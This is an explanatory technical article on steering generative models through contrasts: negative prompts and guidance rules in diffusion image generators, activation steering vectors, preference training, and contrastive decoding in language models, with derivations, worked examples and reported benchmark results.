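# Steering generative models toward and away from described concepts

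## How a contrast steers a generative model

A generative model produces images or text by sampling from probabilities it has learned. Several methods control such a model with a contrast, which is the difference between what the model does under a wanted condition and what it does under an unwanted one. Adding this difference to the model's ordinary computation pushes the output toward one description or example and away from another. Image generators do this with negative prompts. In language models, the idea appears in contrastive decoding, activation steering, and preference training on chosen and rejected answers. An operation that takes a description of good and bad behaviour and moves a model from the bad to the good would be useful for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Whether contrast can do this depends on how it works and how it fails.

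*How does negative prompt work?*, a Stable Diffusion Art tutorial on the image generator Stable Diffusion, starts with the prompt "Portrait photo of a man" and gets men with mustaches. Adding "without mustache" to the prompt makes the mustaches more prominent. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) also reports that Stable Diffusion almost always draws a mustache when asked for a cane-carrying gentleman from the 1800s without one. The tutorial removes the mustaches by leaving the main prompt as it was and typing "mustache" into a second box, the negative prompt. This works because the sampler, the routine that builds the image step by step, computes the direction in which the word "mustache" would push the image and moves the image the opposite way.

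Newer image generators still often include things the prompt tells them to leave out. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, paired each negated prompt with a positive counterpart and compared the resulting images across six generators. Human raters still saw the forbidden concept in 87.3% of the negated images from two of them, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512. The raters often disagreed with one another, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the pattern is clear. The opposite error, where the concept appears only when the prompt forbids it, occurred in 3 of 600 cases. In *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026), nine of eleven models did worse on one negated statement than on one positive statement. Accuracy on colour fell from 85.0% to 31.3%, while accuracy on whether two objects are near each other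 changed little (45.8% to 43.2%). Both benchmarks put the negation inside the main prompt, so they show why users want a separate negative-prompt box but don't measure how well it works.

### What the methods act on

For any prompt, a generative model assigns a probability to every possible output, and these probabilities add up to one. Steering changes this probability distribution.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the program raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Adding to or subtracting from a token's logit therefore multiplies or divides its probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. This causes most of the problems described later in this section.

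Image diffusion models instead learn to predict the noise that is gradually added to pictures during training. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little at every step. It follows the score, the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image, which points in the direction that makes the image more probable. Koulischer and colleagues note that the score is the predicted noise with its sign flipped, divided by a factor that depends on the noise level. Adding and subtracting noise predictions therefore means adding and subtracting gradients of log-probabilities, so subtraction again corresponds to dividing probabilities.

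A network computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer and token position. Much of the work on steering assumes that a concept has its own direction among these vectors, called a concept direction, and that moving an activation forward or backward along it strengthens or weakens the concept in the output. Researchers usually find such a direction from paired examples, such as the same question with two answers, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. Preference training uses similar pairs, each made of a chosen answer and a rejected one.

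### The common form

Most of these methods fit one line:

$$\text{new signal} = \text{base} + \text{strength} \times (\text{positive} - \text{negative})$$

The base is what the model would have computed anyway, or something close to it. The positive term steers the model toward the wanted condition, and the subtracted term steers it away from the unwanted one. Strength is the number that multiplies the contrast. When it is zero, the base is unchanged. An artifact is an unwanted change in the output caused by the steering.

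The formula can act in four places. In the noise prediction of a diffusion model, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *ContrastiveCFG*, give it as

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + \gamma\,(\epsilon_{+} - \epsilon_{-})$$

where the three predictions come from an empty prompt, the wanted prompt and the unwanted prompt, and γ is the strength. If the empty prompt also serves as the negative, the formula becomes classifier-free guidance, the standard way of making an image follow its prompt more closely.

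The second place to apply a contrast is the logits. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applies the image formula to text almost unchanged. It describes the method as vector arithmetic that starts from the prediction under the negative prompt and takes a step of size γ toward the prediction under the wanted prompt, so the base and the negative are the same. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) compares two models instead of two prompts, a strong "expert" and a weak "amateur". Its rule, (1 + β) times the expert's logits minus β times the amateur's, is equivalent to the expert's logits plus β times the expert-minus-amateur difference, so the base and the positive are the same. The choice of base changes what a given strength means from one method to the next.

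The third place to apply a contrast is the model's activations. In the version that Im and Li (2025) found most effective in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, the experimenter runs the model on many paired examples, subtracts the activations for each negative example from those for its positive partner, and averages the differences. The program adds this average, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer while the model writes. The steering vector is computed once, in advance, and used for every prompt, whereas with a negative prompt the sampler recomputes the contrast at every step from the current image.

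The last place a contrast can enter is the training loss, where the formula fits only loosely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to widen the gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected answers, relative to a frozen reference model. The chosen answer is the positive and the rejected answer is the negative, but the finished model needs no extra step to answer a question because training has already built the contrast into its weights. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) use this loss to train a steering method in *MetaSteer*.

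### What a general primitive would have to do

Removing a mustache is an easy task because anyone can see whether it worked, and a slightly different face does no harm. A contrast would have to meet stricter demands to serve as a general primitive for alignment, that is, a basic operation on which other methods build.

A developer who wants less flattery from a chatbot should be able to describe that in words, as image users already do with negative prompts. The steering vectors that Im and Li compare need a set of paired answers for every behaviour, so somebody must first decide what the behaviour and its opposite look like in practice. Jafari and colleagues try to avoid this need by training one intervention on preferences about many concepts and then applying it to concepts outside the training set.

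Successful steering has to change the intended trait and leave the rest alone. Jafari and colleagues regard balancing steering against the model's general usefulness as the problem common to all steering. A test that checks only whether an unwanted trait is gone can miss damage to the rest of the output. An image with no bench in it satisfies a ban on wooden benches, so Elfatairy and colleagues count "a non-wooden bench" as a success only when a bench appears. Similarly, a language model steered away from flattery could pass such a test by producing gibberish.

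If adding a vector produces more of a trait, subtracting it should produce less, without other unexpected changes. Im and Li tested this on a Llama chat model with seven behaviours, using questions with two possible answers. The model picked the answer showing corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, 90% of the time with the averaged-difference vector added and 16% with it subtracted. For refusing requests, the figures were 90% and 20%. But good data don't guarantee this reversibility. A vector built from the same pairs by taking the direction in which the differences vary most left refusal at 64% whether it was added or subtracted.

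The favourable numbers also come from an easy setting. Each question offered two answers, so moving away from one meant moving toward the other, and the experimenters picked the best strength separately for each sign. Open-ended output has no built-in opposite. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced a NOT operator for diffusion models in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*. They warn that the negation of "dark" could be "bright" or random noise, so they always pair the unwanted concept with a wanted one that the sampler can move toward.

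### Dividing by a concept and excluding it

The methods above that subtract log-probabilities or their gradients do not exclude the images that match a negative prompt. Exclusion is the natural reading, though, and the Stable Diffusion Art tutorial illustrates the negative prompt that way, with a map of all images of men from which the region of men with mustaches is "excluded".

Write $p(x)$ for the probability of an output $x$ and $p(c\mid x)$ for the chance that $x$ shows the unwanted concept $c$. By Bayes' rule, $p(c\mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$. Take the plain form of negative prompting, which starts from the model's ordinary prediction and subtracts λ times the difference between the unwanted prediction and the ordinary one. In terms of probabilities, that aims at

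$$\frac{p(x)}{p(c\mid x)^{\lambda}}$$

which is division by the concept. Excluding the concept would mean aiming at

$$p(x)\,\bigl(1 - p(c\mid x)\bigr)$$

An example with three outcomes shows how much these differ. Suppose A is an ordinary portrait, B is a Victorian portrait, and C is a patch of grey static that the model almost never produces. The unwanted concept is a mustache, and λ is 1.

| Outcome | Base probability | Chance of a mustache | After dividing | After excluding |
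|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary portrait | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| B, Victorian portrait | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| C, static | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Dividing gives 0.60/0.10 = 6, 0.39/0.90 ≈ 0.43 and 0.01/0.001 = 10, and rescaling these to add up to one gives the fourth column. Excluding gives 0.54, 0.039 and just under 0.01 before rescaling. Both operations make the Victorian portrait less likely. But division also raises the static from 1% to 61%, only because static contains even fewer mustaches than an ordinary portrait does. Increasing the strength makes this worse, and at λ = 2 the static has more than 99% of the probability. If the excluding factor is squared too, the ordinary portrait rises to 97% and the static stays at 2%.

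The factor $1 - p(c\mid x)$ never exceeds one, so multiplying by it raises an outcome's probability only through rescaling, whereas $1/p(c\mid x)$ grows without limit as $p(c\mid x)$ approaches zero. Koulischer and colleagues point out that dividing by $p(c\mid x)$ may give quantities with no finite total, in which case no probability distribution corresponds to them. Chang and colleagues describe the practical result as samples from low-density regions or from outside the data.

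Exclusion can also be written as a contrast. Its away-from signal is the same one, multiplied by the odds $p(c\mid x)/(1 - p(c\mid x))$. For the three outcomes the odds are about 0.11, 9 and 0.001, so the push is strong at the Victorian portrait and close to zero at the static. A fixed strength does not shrink when the unwanted concept is unlikely. In a two-dimensional toy model with three well-separated clusters, Koulischer and colleagues found that ordinary negative prompting pushes hardest far from the unwanted cluster, where there is nothing to avoid. They warn against reading too much into this result, because real images are far more complex than three clusters and negative prompts have proved useful in practice.

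The problem with the static also occurs in real language models. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's. In one example, where the right next token was "1961", the token with the highest contrast was "NetMessage", which is nonsense there. The large model gave it a probability of about 3 in a billion, but the small model gave it one tens of thousands of times lower, and the contrast depends only on the ratio. The paper's plausibility constraint prevents this by first discarding any token less than a tenth as probable as the large model's top choice. The same rule would discard the static, whose 0.01 is below a tenth of 0.60, and dividing the other two would then give 0.93 and 0.07, nearly what exclusion gives. A language model can apply this check easily because it computes a probability for every possible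 next token. A diffusion model supplies only the score, which gives the direction for the sampler to move but not the probability of the current image.

Exclusion needs an estimate of $p(c\mid x)$, and Chang and colleagues observe that it reliably avoids a concept only if this probability is close to one for everything that shows the concept. The Victorian portrait, for which the estimate is 0.90, still keeps 7% of the output probability after exclusion. If each kind of picture keeps its own rate of mustaches, then mustaches appear in about 41% of outputs before steering, 15% after exclusion and 6% after division. Division would therefore score better on a test that counted only mustaches, even though most of its output is static.

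## Negative prompts in image generators

Typing "mustache" into the negative-prompt box changes one term in a calculation that the sampler repeats at every step. The effect on the picture depends heavily on timing because of how diffusion models turn noise into images.

### From noise to image

During training, a program mixes a real image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

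The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the proportions of image and noise in the mixture. It is close to 1 for a nearly clean image and close to 0 for nearly pure noise. The network is trained to predict the noise from the mixture, the noise level and a caption.

To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and runs a loop, often a few dozen times. The network predicts the noise $\hat\epsilon$ in the current image. The sampler then solves the mixing equation for the clean image, which gives an estimate of the finished picture:

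$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} - \hat\epsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

It mixes this estimate with slightly less noise than before and passes the result back to the network.

Early estimates are blurry because many different pictures are consistent with the same noisy image, and the best single guess is their average. According to Koulischer and colleagues, large shapes and main colours typically settle first, then recognisable objects, then fine detail, although the timing varies with the prompt. The factor that multiplies $\hat\epsilon$ is also larger in the early, high-noise steps, so a given change in the predicted noise moves the estimated picture about ten times as far at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$ as at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$. This is one reason why steering in the first few steps can rearrange a whole scene.

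The prompt acts through the noise prediction. Developers drop the caption from some training examples at random, so the same network can also predict noise without a prompt. Classifier-free guidance runs the network both ways at every step and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + \gamma\,(\epsilon_+ - \epsilon_\varnothing) = (1+w)\,\epsilon_+ - w\,\epsilon_\varnothing, \qquad \gamma = 1+w$$

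At $w = 0$ the sampler uses the ordinary prompted prediction. Larger values of $w$ move the prediction past this one, directly away from the unprompted prediction.

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, show that under guidance neither of two standard samplers, DDPM and DDIM, produces the distribution $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^{\gamma}$. Chang and colleagues give the common description of guided images as samples from this distribution, which favours images matching the prompt $c$ more strongly than the training data do. The samplers apply the power separately at each noise level, and raising a noisy distribution to a power gives a different result from adding noise to a distribution that already includes the power. Bradley and Nakkiran prove that, in the limit of very small steps, guidance amounts to alternating between denoising toward ordinary prompted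 images and sharpening the result. The same mismatch arises when the power is negative, so $p(x)/p(c\mid x)^{\lambda}$ describes where a negative prompt pushes at each noise level, but the finished images need not follow that distribution.

### What guidance amplifies and suppresses

Without guidance, prompted images are generic. Li, Wang and Qu (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance*, generated different classes of object from the same starting noise and found that the pictures shared much of their structure. They also found that the generated classes were closer together than classes of real photographs, and that guidance moved the generated classes apart.

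To find out how, they replaced the network with a linear model that knows only two things about a set of images: the average image, $\mu$, and the covariance, which records how pixels vary together. In this model the guidance term has an exact form. Write $c$ for images of the wanted class, $u$ for all images, and $\sigma$ for the noise level:

$$\frac{w}{\sigma^2}\Bigl[(I-\tilde\Sigma_u)(\mu_c-\mu_u) + (\tilde\Sigma_c-\tilde\Sigma_u)(x-\mu_c)\Bigr]$$

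Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance with each variance $v$ replaced by $v/(v+\sigma^2)$, which shrinks patterns that the noise drowns out.

The first part, a mean shift, moves the image roughly from the average of all images toward the average of the wanted class. The second part amplifies visual patterns that vary more within the class than across all images and suppresses those that vary less. For the class "tench", a fish that people in the training photographs often hold up to the camera, guidance strengthened the figure of a person holding a fish.

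The amplification compounds over the sampling run. If both sets of images vary along the same patterns, and the starting noise is much larger than any of them, Li and colleagues' solution multiplies each pattern by about $(v_c/v_u)^{w/2}$, where $v_c$ is the pattern's variance in the wanted class, $v_u$ is its variance in the other set, and $w$ is the strength. At $w = 2$, a pattern with four times as much variance in the wanted class as in the other set becomes four times as strong, and one with a quarter as much shrinks to a quarter of its strength.

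Li and colleagues then applied the parts separately to a real diffusion model. At high and moderate noise, the mean shift alone reproduced most of the effect of guidance. It adds the same vector to every picture, which makes the pictures more alike, and their measured quality fell beyond a certain strength. The amplifying and suppressing terms kept each picture's layout and could be applied at higher strengths. At low noise, where guidance mostly refines detail, the linear model no longer matched the real one, so it is best at explaining layout. The experiments used class labels instead of written prompts.

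A negative prompt takes the place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula:

$$\hat\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_+ - w\,\epsilon_- = \epsilon_\varnothing + (1+w)(\epsilon_+-\epsilon_\varnothing) - w\,(\epsilon_--\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The right-hand side separates the toward signal from the away-from signal. A single number, $w$, sets the strength of both, so a user who wants stronger removal also gets a more exaggerated version of the main prompt. At $w = 6$, the toward signal has strength 7 and the away-from signal has strength 6. The substitution adds no computation, since the network still runs twice per step.

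Li and colleagues did not study negative prompts, but their algebra does not require $u$ to stand for all images. If $u$ stands for only the unwanted images, the mean shift points from the average unwanted image toward the average wanted one. The sampler applies this shift whether or not the current picture contains anything unwanted.

### When a negative prompt takes effect

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, made an early study of when negative prompts take effect, using Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps. They examined the cross-attention layers, through which a prompt's words act on regions of the image. These layers give each word a weight at every location, and the weights form a heat map of where the word applies. When "glasses" was in the main prompt, its heat map concentrated on a woman's face within the first four steps. When it was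 in the negative prompt, this did not happen until about step 8. Similarly, the heat map for "rusty" as a negative prompt concentrated on a coin only after the coin had formed.

The delay occurs because the network processes the two prompts in separate runs, whose outputs are combined only by subtraction at the end of each step. The negative prompt "glasses" doesn't mention a woman, so its run can place glasses on her face only when the noisy image already shows a face.

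Ban and colleagues measured the delay by dividing the attention strength of the negative word by that of the most closely related word in the main prompt, such as "woman" for "glasses". Across ten prompt pairs with ten random seeds each, the ratio peaked at step 5 for nouns and levelled off around step 10 for adjectives. They explain removal as cancellation, in which both runs predict the object in the same place and subtracting one from the other leaves little of it. In a successful case, the negative prompt's attention reached a potted plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed case, it reached the plant at step 8, when the plant was nearly complete, and changed only details. These examples fit the explanation, but heat maps alone can't establish it.

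Applying a negative prompt early can add the object it was meant to exclude. In one example, the main prompt alone produced a person without glasses, but adding "glasses" as a negative prompt during only the first three steps produced one with glasses.

Ban and colleagues call this reverse activation and explain it with the example of an Eiffel Tower against a clear sky. An empty sky and a complete tower are both likely images, but a faint, blurry outline of a tower is unlikely. The model normally turns such an outline back into plain sky, so no tower forms unless a prompt strengthens the outline. However, subtracting tower features from an even sky leaves the same outline as adding them would. The prediction for the main prompt then starts to include a tower at that spot. While the negative prompt stays on, its subtraction outweighs this effect. If it stops after three steps, the main prompt's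 prediction completes the tower.

They tested two parts of this account. With five prompt pairs and ten seeds each, adding the negative prompt increased the component of the main prompt's prediction that pointed toward the unwanted object, which directly supports the first part. For the second part, that the pull persists, they found that successive noise predictions had a cosine similarity of up to 99.5% over the first 25 steps. This is weaker evidence, because an image that is mostly noise changes little from one step to the next, so successive predictions would be similar anyway.

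The practical advice is to start the negative prompt a few steps into generation. In Ban and colleagues' tests, a negative prompt that began at step 1 needed about ten steps to remove an object, while one that began at step 6 needed about four. After step 11, removal no longer worked. They chose a window of steps 5 to 15 and tested it on captions from six datasets, with 1,000 prompts per dataset and five seeds per prompt. According to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can judge images, the window removed the object in about 54% of cases, against 63% when the negative prompt acted at every step. (The caption of their results table reverses these two figures, but the paper's own ratio of 85% fits only this order.) However, GPT-4V judged the windowed image closer to the original in about 83% of comparisons.

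### Scaling the push to the concept's presence

A fixed window suits the average prompt, but objects appear at different moments in different pictures, and some pictures never contain the unwanted object at all. Koulischer and colleagues instead let the strength depend on the current image. Their derivation replaces division by the concept's probability with exclusion, $p(x)\,(1-p(c\mid x))$. The sampler needs the gradient of its logarithm, and the new part of that gradient is

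$$\nabla\log\bigl(1-p(c\mid x)\bigr) = -\frac{\nabla p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)} = -\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)}\,\nabla\log p(c\mid x)$$

The last step uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$. By Bayes' rule, $\nabla\log p(c\mid x)$ is the score under the unwanted prompt minus the unprompted score, which is exactly what ordinary negative prompting subtracts. Exclusion therefore keeps the direction of the push and replaces the fixed strength $\lambda$ with

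$$\lambda(x,t) = \lambda_0\,\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)}$$

Dynamic Negative Guidance scales the push away from a concept by the odds that the concept is present, multiplied by an overall strength $\lambda_0$ that the user sets. If the estimate of $p(c\mid x)$ starts low, the method also delays the push in the early steps, as Ban and colleagues advise, without requiring the user to choose a window.

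The difficulty is estimating $p(c\mid x)$, since a diffusion model doesn't supply it. Koulischer and colleagues start from a guess, such as 1%, and update it after every step:

$$\log p \;\leftarrow\; \log p + \frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\Bigl(\lVert x_t-\mu_\varnothing\rVert^2 - \lVert x_t-\mu_-\rVert^2\Bigr)$$

Here $\mu_\varnothing$ and $\mu_-$ are the average next images under the unprompted and unwanted predictions, and $\sigma_t$ is the size of the random noise in the step. If the actual image lands closer to the unwanted prediction than to the unprompted one, the estimate rises. Evidence against the concept tends to be much larger than evidence for it, because a model that can draw only cats denoises a truck very badly, while a general model denoises both trucks and cats well. The method compensates by scaling the updates down, typically to about a fifth, and adding a small upward bias.

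The first tests of the method used one-dimensional mixtures of bell curves, where every probability can be calculated exactly. With the exact $p(c\mid x)$, pushing away from one curve gave the same result as guiding toward the others. Plain negative prompting failed completely to reproduce that distribution. The estimated probability also followed the exact one when averaged over 100,000 samples.

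The next tests used models of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. Each collection has ten classes, and the researchers removed four from each, one at a time. They measured image quality on 10,240 pictures per setting and compared methods at equal rates of removal. When almost no forbidden images remained, Dynamic Negative Guidance kept better quality and a better balance among the other classes in all eight cases. With lighter removal, an older method called Safe Latent Diffusion, which sets the strength separately for each pixel, could give better quality, for example when airplanes still made up about 3% of the output, down from 10%.

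True exclusion would have left the remaining classes equally common, but the method did not quite achieve this. With the digit 0 removed, the model drew too many 1s and 7s, which look least like a 0, and too few 2s and 5s.

Koulischer and colleagues tested negative prompting methods on Stable Diffusion 2 with five prompts, pairing each with a related and an unrelated negative prompt. For an English breakfast, these were "Egg, sausage" and "The view of a skyline". A good method should change the picture when the negative prompt is related and leave it alone otherwise. With ordinary negative prompting, "Kids playing football" removed all the people from one picture of a medieval feast, probably because of the word "kids". The researchers scored each method by how much more the related prompt changed the image than the unrelated one did, averaged over 32 images. Dynamic Negative Guidance scored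 higher on all five prompts, with a mean of 0.052 against about 0.01. This shows that it stops steering the image when the negative prompt is unrelated, but not that it removes eggs more reliably, because no detector checked for them and the researchers tuned the settings for each prompt.

### When concepts overlap

A digit is either a 0 or it isn't, but descriptions of pictures overlap. Chang and colleagues object that exclusion removes too little in such cases, and their ContrastiveCFG uses a different rule for the strength. It compares the unwanted noise prediction with the unprompted one. With $d$ for the distance between them and $\tau$ for a constant, it multiplies the away-from signal by

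$$\frac{2e^{-\tau d^2}}{1+e^{-\tau d^2}}$$

This factor is 1 when the predictions agree, about 0.54 when $\tau d^2 = 1$, and about 0.01 when $\tau d^2 = 5$. The method treats a large disagreement as a sign that the current image has little to do with the unwanted concept. Unlike the odds, the factor can never exceed 1. The drawback is that nobody has a formula for the sampler's target distribution.

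Chang and colleagues tested negative prompting on 100 pairs of easily confused ImageNet classes, such as malamute and Siberian husky. They guided generation toward one class and away from the other, produced 100 images per pair, and had a separate classifier label them. Their comparison includes Perp-Neg, which removes the part of the negative guidance that runs parallel to the positive guidance so that the two don't conflict.

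| Method | Wanted class | Avoids unwanted class | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompting | 49.6% | 99.96% | 457 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 83.1% | 98.9% | 215 |
| Perp-Neg | 85.4% | 99.6% | 215 |
| ContrastiveCFG | 91.0% | 99.3% | 191 |

Every method avoided the unwanted class almost perfectly. Plain negative prompting avoided it best, but half of its images no longer showed the wanted class. Steering away from huskies also removes much of what makes a dog look like a malamute, because the two breeds share most of their features.

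The gaps between methods were smaller with written prompts. Chang and colleagues adapted an image-editing benchmark and asked a vision-language model whether each picture met both the positive and the negative prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 78% of pictures did so with ContrastiveCFG, 75% with Dynamic Negative Guidance and 73% with plain negative prompting. On the larger SDXL model, ContrastiveCFG and Safe Latent Diffusion both reached 81%, plain negative prompting 79% and Dynamic Negative Guidance 78%. The more complex methods mostly helped, but on ordinary prompts plain negative prompting does less badly than the theory suggests.

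### Instability near certainty

The odds in Dynamic Negative Guidance are sensitive to small errors when the estimated probability is close to 1. The odds are 99 at a probability of 0.99 and 999 at 0.999, so an error of less than one percentage point in the estimate can multiply the push by about ten. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Removal Guidance* that practical versions have to cap the estimate for this reason.

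Choi and colleagues also found the opposite failure with open-ended text, where the push often stays close to zero. "Not violent" covers an unlimited range of pictures, unlike "not a cat" in a dataset of ten classes, and the estimated probability often never gets near 1. They tried to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from producing nudity in response to adversarial prompts, which are designed to get past such defences. Raising $\lambda_0$ from 1 to 10 didn't help, and on a prompt set called P4D the share of unsafe images rose from 52% to 64%. Making the probability estimate react four times as strongly to each step brought the share down to 13%, but images for harmless prompts then matched their captions less well and drifted further from the original model's output. Some came out blurred or oversaturated. These results may not apply to the original Dynamic Negative Guidance, which brought little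 benefit in their experiments, so they used their own version with a different approximation for combining the two prompts.

Their alternative avoids probabilities altogether. At each step it computes

$$\lVert \epsilon_+ - \epsilon_\varnothing\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_+ - \epsilon_-\rVert^2$$

This number is large when the user's prompt has a strong effect and that effect resembles the unwanted concept. The method combines the current value with those from earlier steps into a score for the concept's presence. If the score is below a threshold, the method leaves the noise prediction untouched. If it is above, the method calculates the smallest change to the prediction that brings the score back down to the threshold. The change therefore grows in proportion to the excess and does not become extremely large when the concept is almost certainly present. In practice, the method multiplies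 the change by a further constant to make removal more robust.

On the P4D prompt set, a classifier flagged 85% of images as unsafe without any defence, 34% with plain negative prompting, 23% with Dynamic Negative Guidance and 3% with Concept Removal Guidance. Concept Removal Guidance also did best on four of the other five prompt sets. On the fifth, MMA-Diff, Dynamic Negative Guidance did slightly better, with 14% against 16%. For harmless prompts, Concept Removal Guidance produced the images closest to those of the unmodified model. It also kept its advantage on P4D with two newer models, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, where 6% of its images were unsafe.

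Violence was harder to suppress. With the negative prompt "Bleeding, Blood, Gun, Weapon, Wounded", 25% to 30% of images from adversarial prompts still counted as violent. Better control of the strength can't make up for an incomplete description of what to avoid. Choi and colleagues list the choice of negative prompt among the method's limitations, and they warn that attackers who adapt to the defence may get past it.

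### Models that use only a few steps

All of these rules assume that the prompted and unwanted predictions describe roughly the same picture. That assumption fails in models that developers have compressed to between one and eight steps for speed. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, explain the problem by rewriting guidance in terms of the estimated finished image:

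$$\hat x_0 = \hat x_0^{+} + \phi\,(\hat x_0^{+} - \hat x_0^{-})$$

In a 30-step model, the estimates for the two prompts stay close because the sampler refines a shared image gradually. A few-step model forms most of the image in a single step, so the two prompts can lead to different compositions. Subtracting one estimate from the other then produces severe artifacts.

Two fixes from 2025 move the contrast into the network's attention layers. For each patch of the image, these layers add up vectors called values, one for each word of the prompt, weighted by the word's relevance to the patch. Value Sign Flip, proposed by Guo and Du, reverses the sign of the values from the negative prompt, so it removes more of the unwanted concept from patches where the unwanted word is more relevant.

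Normalized Attention Guidance computes the attention output once for each prompt and extrapolates between the two:

$$\tilde Z = Z_+ + \phi\,(Z_+ - Z_-)$$

This can produce vectors unlike any the later layers were trained on, so the method adds two safeguards. It first shrinks the result to a set limit if it is too large compared with $Z_+$. It then blends the result with $Z_+$. Without these safeguards, quality fell quickly once $\phi$ passed 5, but with both, pictures kept their structure and colours in a test at $\phi = 20$.

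Chen and colleagues tested the method on seven models that normally run without classifier-free guidance, six of which use eight steps or fewer. The method improved prompt adherence, image quality and predicted human preference on all seven. In a user study with the four-step model Flux-Schnell, votes for the guided images exceeded votes against them by 25 percentage points on prompt adherence and 34 on visual appeal. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a 25-step model that already used ordinary guidance, the margins were 9 and 16 points.

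The benchmark figures provide little evidence about removing objects, however, because the negative prompt was always "Low resolution, blurry". They show that the method can make pictures sharper and more attractive. The evidence for removing specific content, such as glasses or a tiger, consists of example images. The paper also includes failures, such as one in which the negative prompt "Color photography" did not fully suppress the colour.

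## Contrastive decoding in language models

Contrastive decoding generates text from a strong language model while steering away from what a weaker model would write.

### A weak model as the unwanted condition

Li and colleagues introduced contrastive decoding in 2022 to keep language models from getting stuck in loops, which tends to happen when a model always writes the most probable text. They reported that 71% of the four-word sequences GPT-2 XL wrote this way were repeats. Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities avoids the loops, but one unlucky choice can send the text off topic.

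Contrastive decoding scores each candidate token $x$ by

$$\log p_{\text{strong}}(x) - \log p_{\text{weak}}(x)$$

and searches for the continuation with the highest total score. In one pairing, the strong model has 13 billion parameters and the weak one, from the same family, has 125 million.

Both models tend to repeat themselves, but the small one does so more strongly, even though it isn't trained to write badly. When both rank a repeated word first, the large model usually leaves more probability for other good continuations, so the subtraction penalises the repeated word. On Wikipedia text, Li and colleagues found that repetitive passages had an average log-probability of −0.79 per token, against −3.20 for human writing, so a search for probable text strongly favours repetition. The contrastive score reversed the order, with 0.21 for repetitive passages and 0.62 for human writing.

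Human raters preferred the coherence of text from contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as that of text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples only from the most probable tokens. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared it with contrastive search, which uses a single model and penalises tokens whose internal representations resemble those of earlier tokens. Raters preferred contrastive search in 65% to 68.5% of comparisons, although MAUVE, an automatic measure of similarity to human text, ranked contrastive decoding higher. Contrastive decoding penalises repetition only to the extent that the weak model is more prone to it than the strong model, and in one example it produced a news story full of repeated phrases.

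### The plausibility constraint

Suppose the next token could be a sensible word, a repeat of an earlier word, or a stray fragment of computer code:

| Next token | Strong model | Weak model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible word | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Repeated word | 0.299 | 0.3999 | 0.75 |
| Code fragment | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 |

The repeated word loses, as intended, but the nearly impossible code fragment wins easily, like "NetMessage" in Li and colleagues' example.

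The plausibility constraint keeps a token only if

$$p_{\text{strong}}(x) \ge \alpha \max_{w} p_{\text{strong}}(w)$$

With α at 0.1, the threshold in this example is 0.07. This excludes the code fragment, so the sensible word scores highest. When Li and colleagues removed the constraint from a GPT-2 system, its MAUVE score fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

The opposite error happens when both models give a correct token a high probability. GPT-2 splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its contrast is only 0.0006, lower than that of many bad continuations. The constraint fixes this case too, because the other tokens have a combined probability of only about 0.01, so none can reach the threshold of 0.099.

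The threshold doesn't fix every such case. Suppose both models give the right word a probability of 0.85, while a wrong word gets 0.10 from the strong model and 0.05 from the weak one. The wrong word passes the threshold of 0.085 and then ranks higher, because its ratio is 2 and the right word's is 1, even though the strong model gives the right word 8.5 times the probability.

### Keeping the strong model's prediction

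The later version by O'Brien and Lewis reduces this problem by keeping the strong model's own prediction in the score:

$$(1+\beta)\,s_{\text{strong}} - \beta\,s_{\text{weak}}$$

Here $s$ stands for a token's logit and β for the strength of the contrast. Before the plausibility constraint, the resulting probabilities are proportional to

$$p_{\text{strong}}(x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{strong}}(x)}{p_{\text{weak}}(x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

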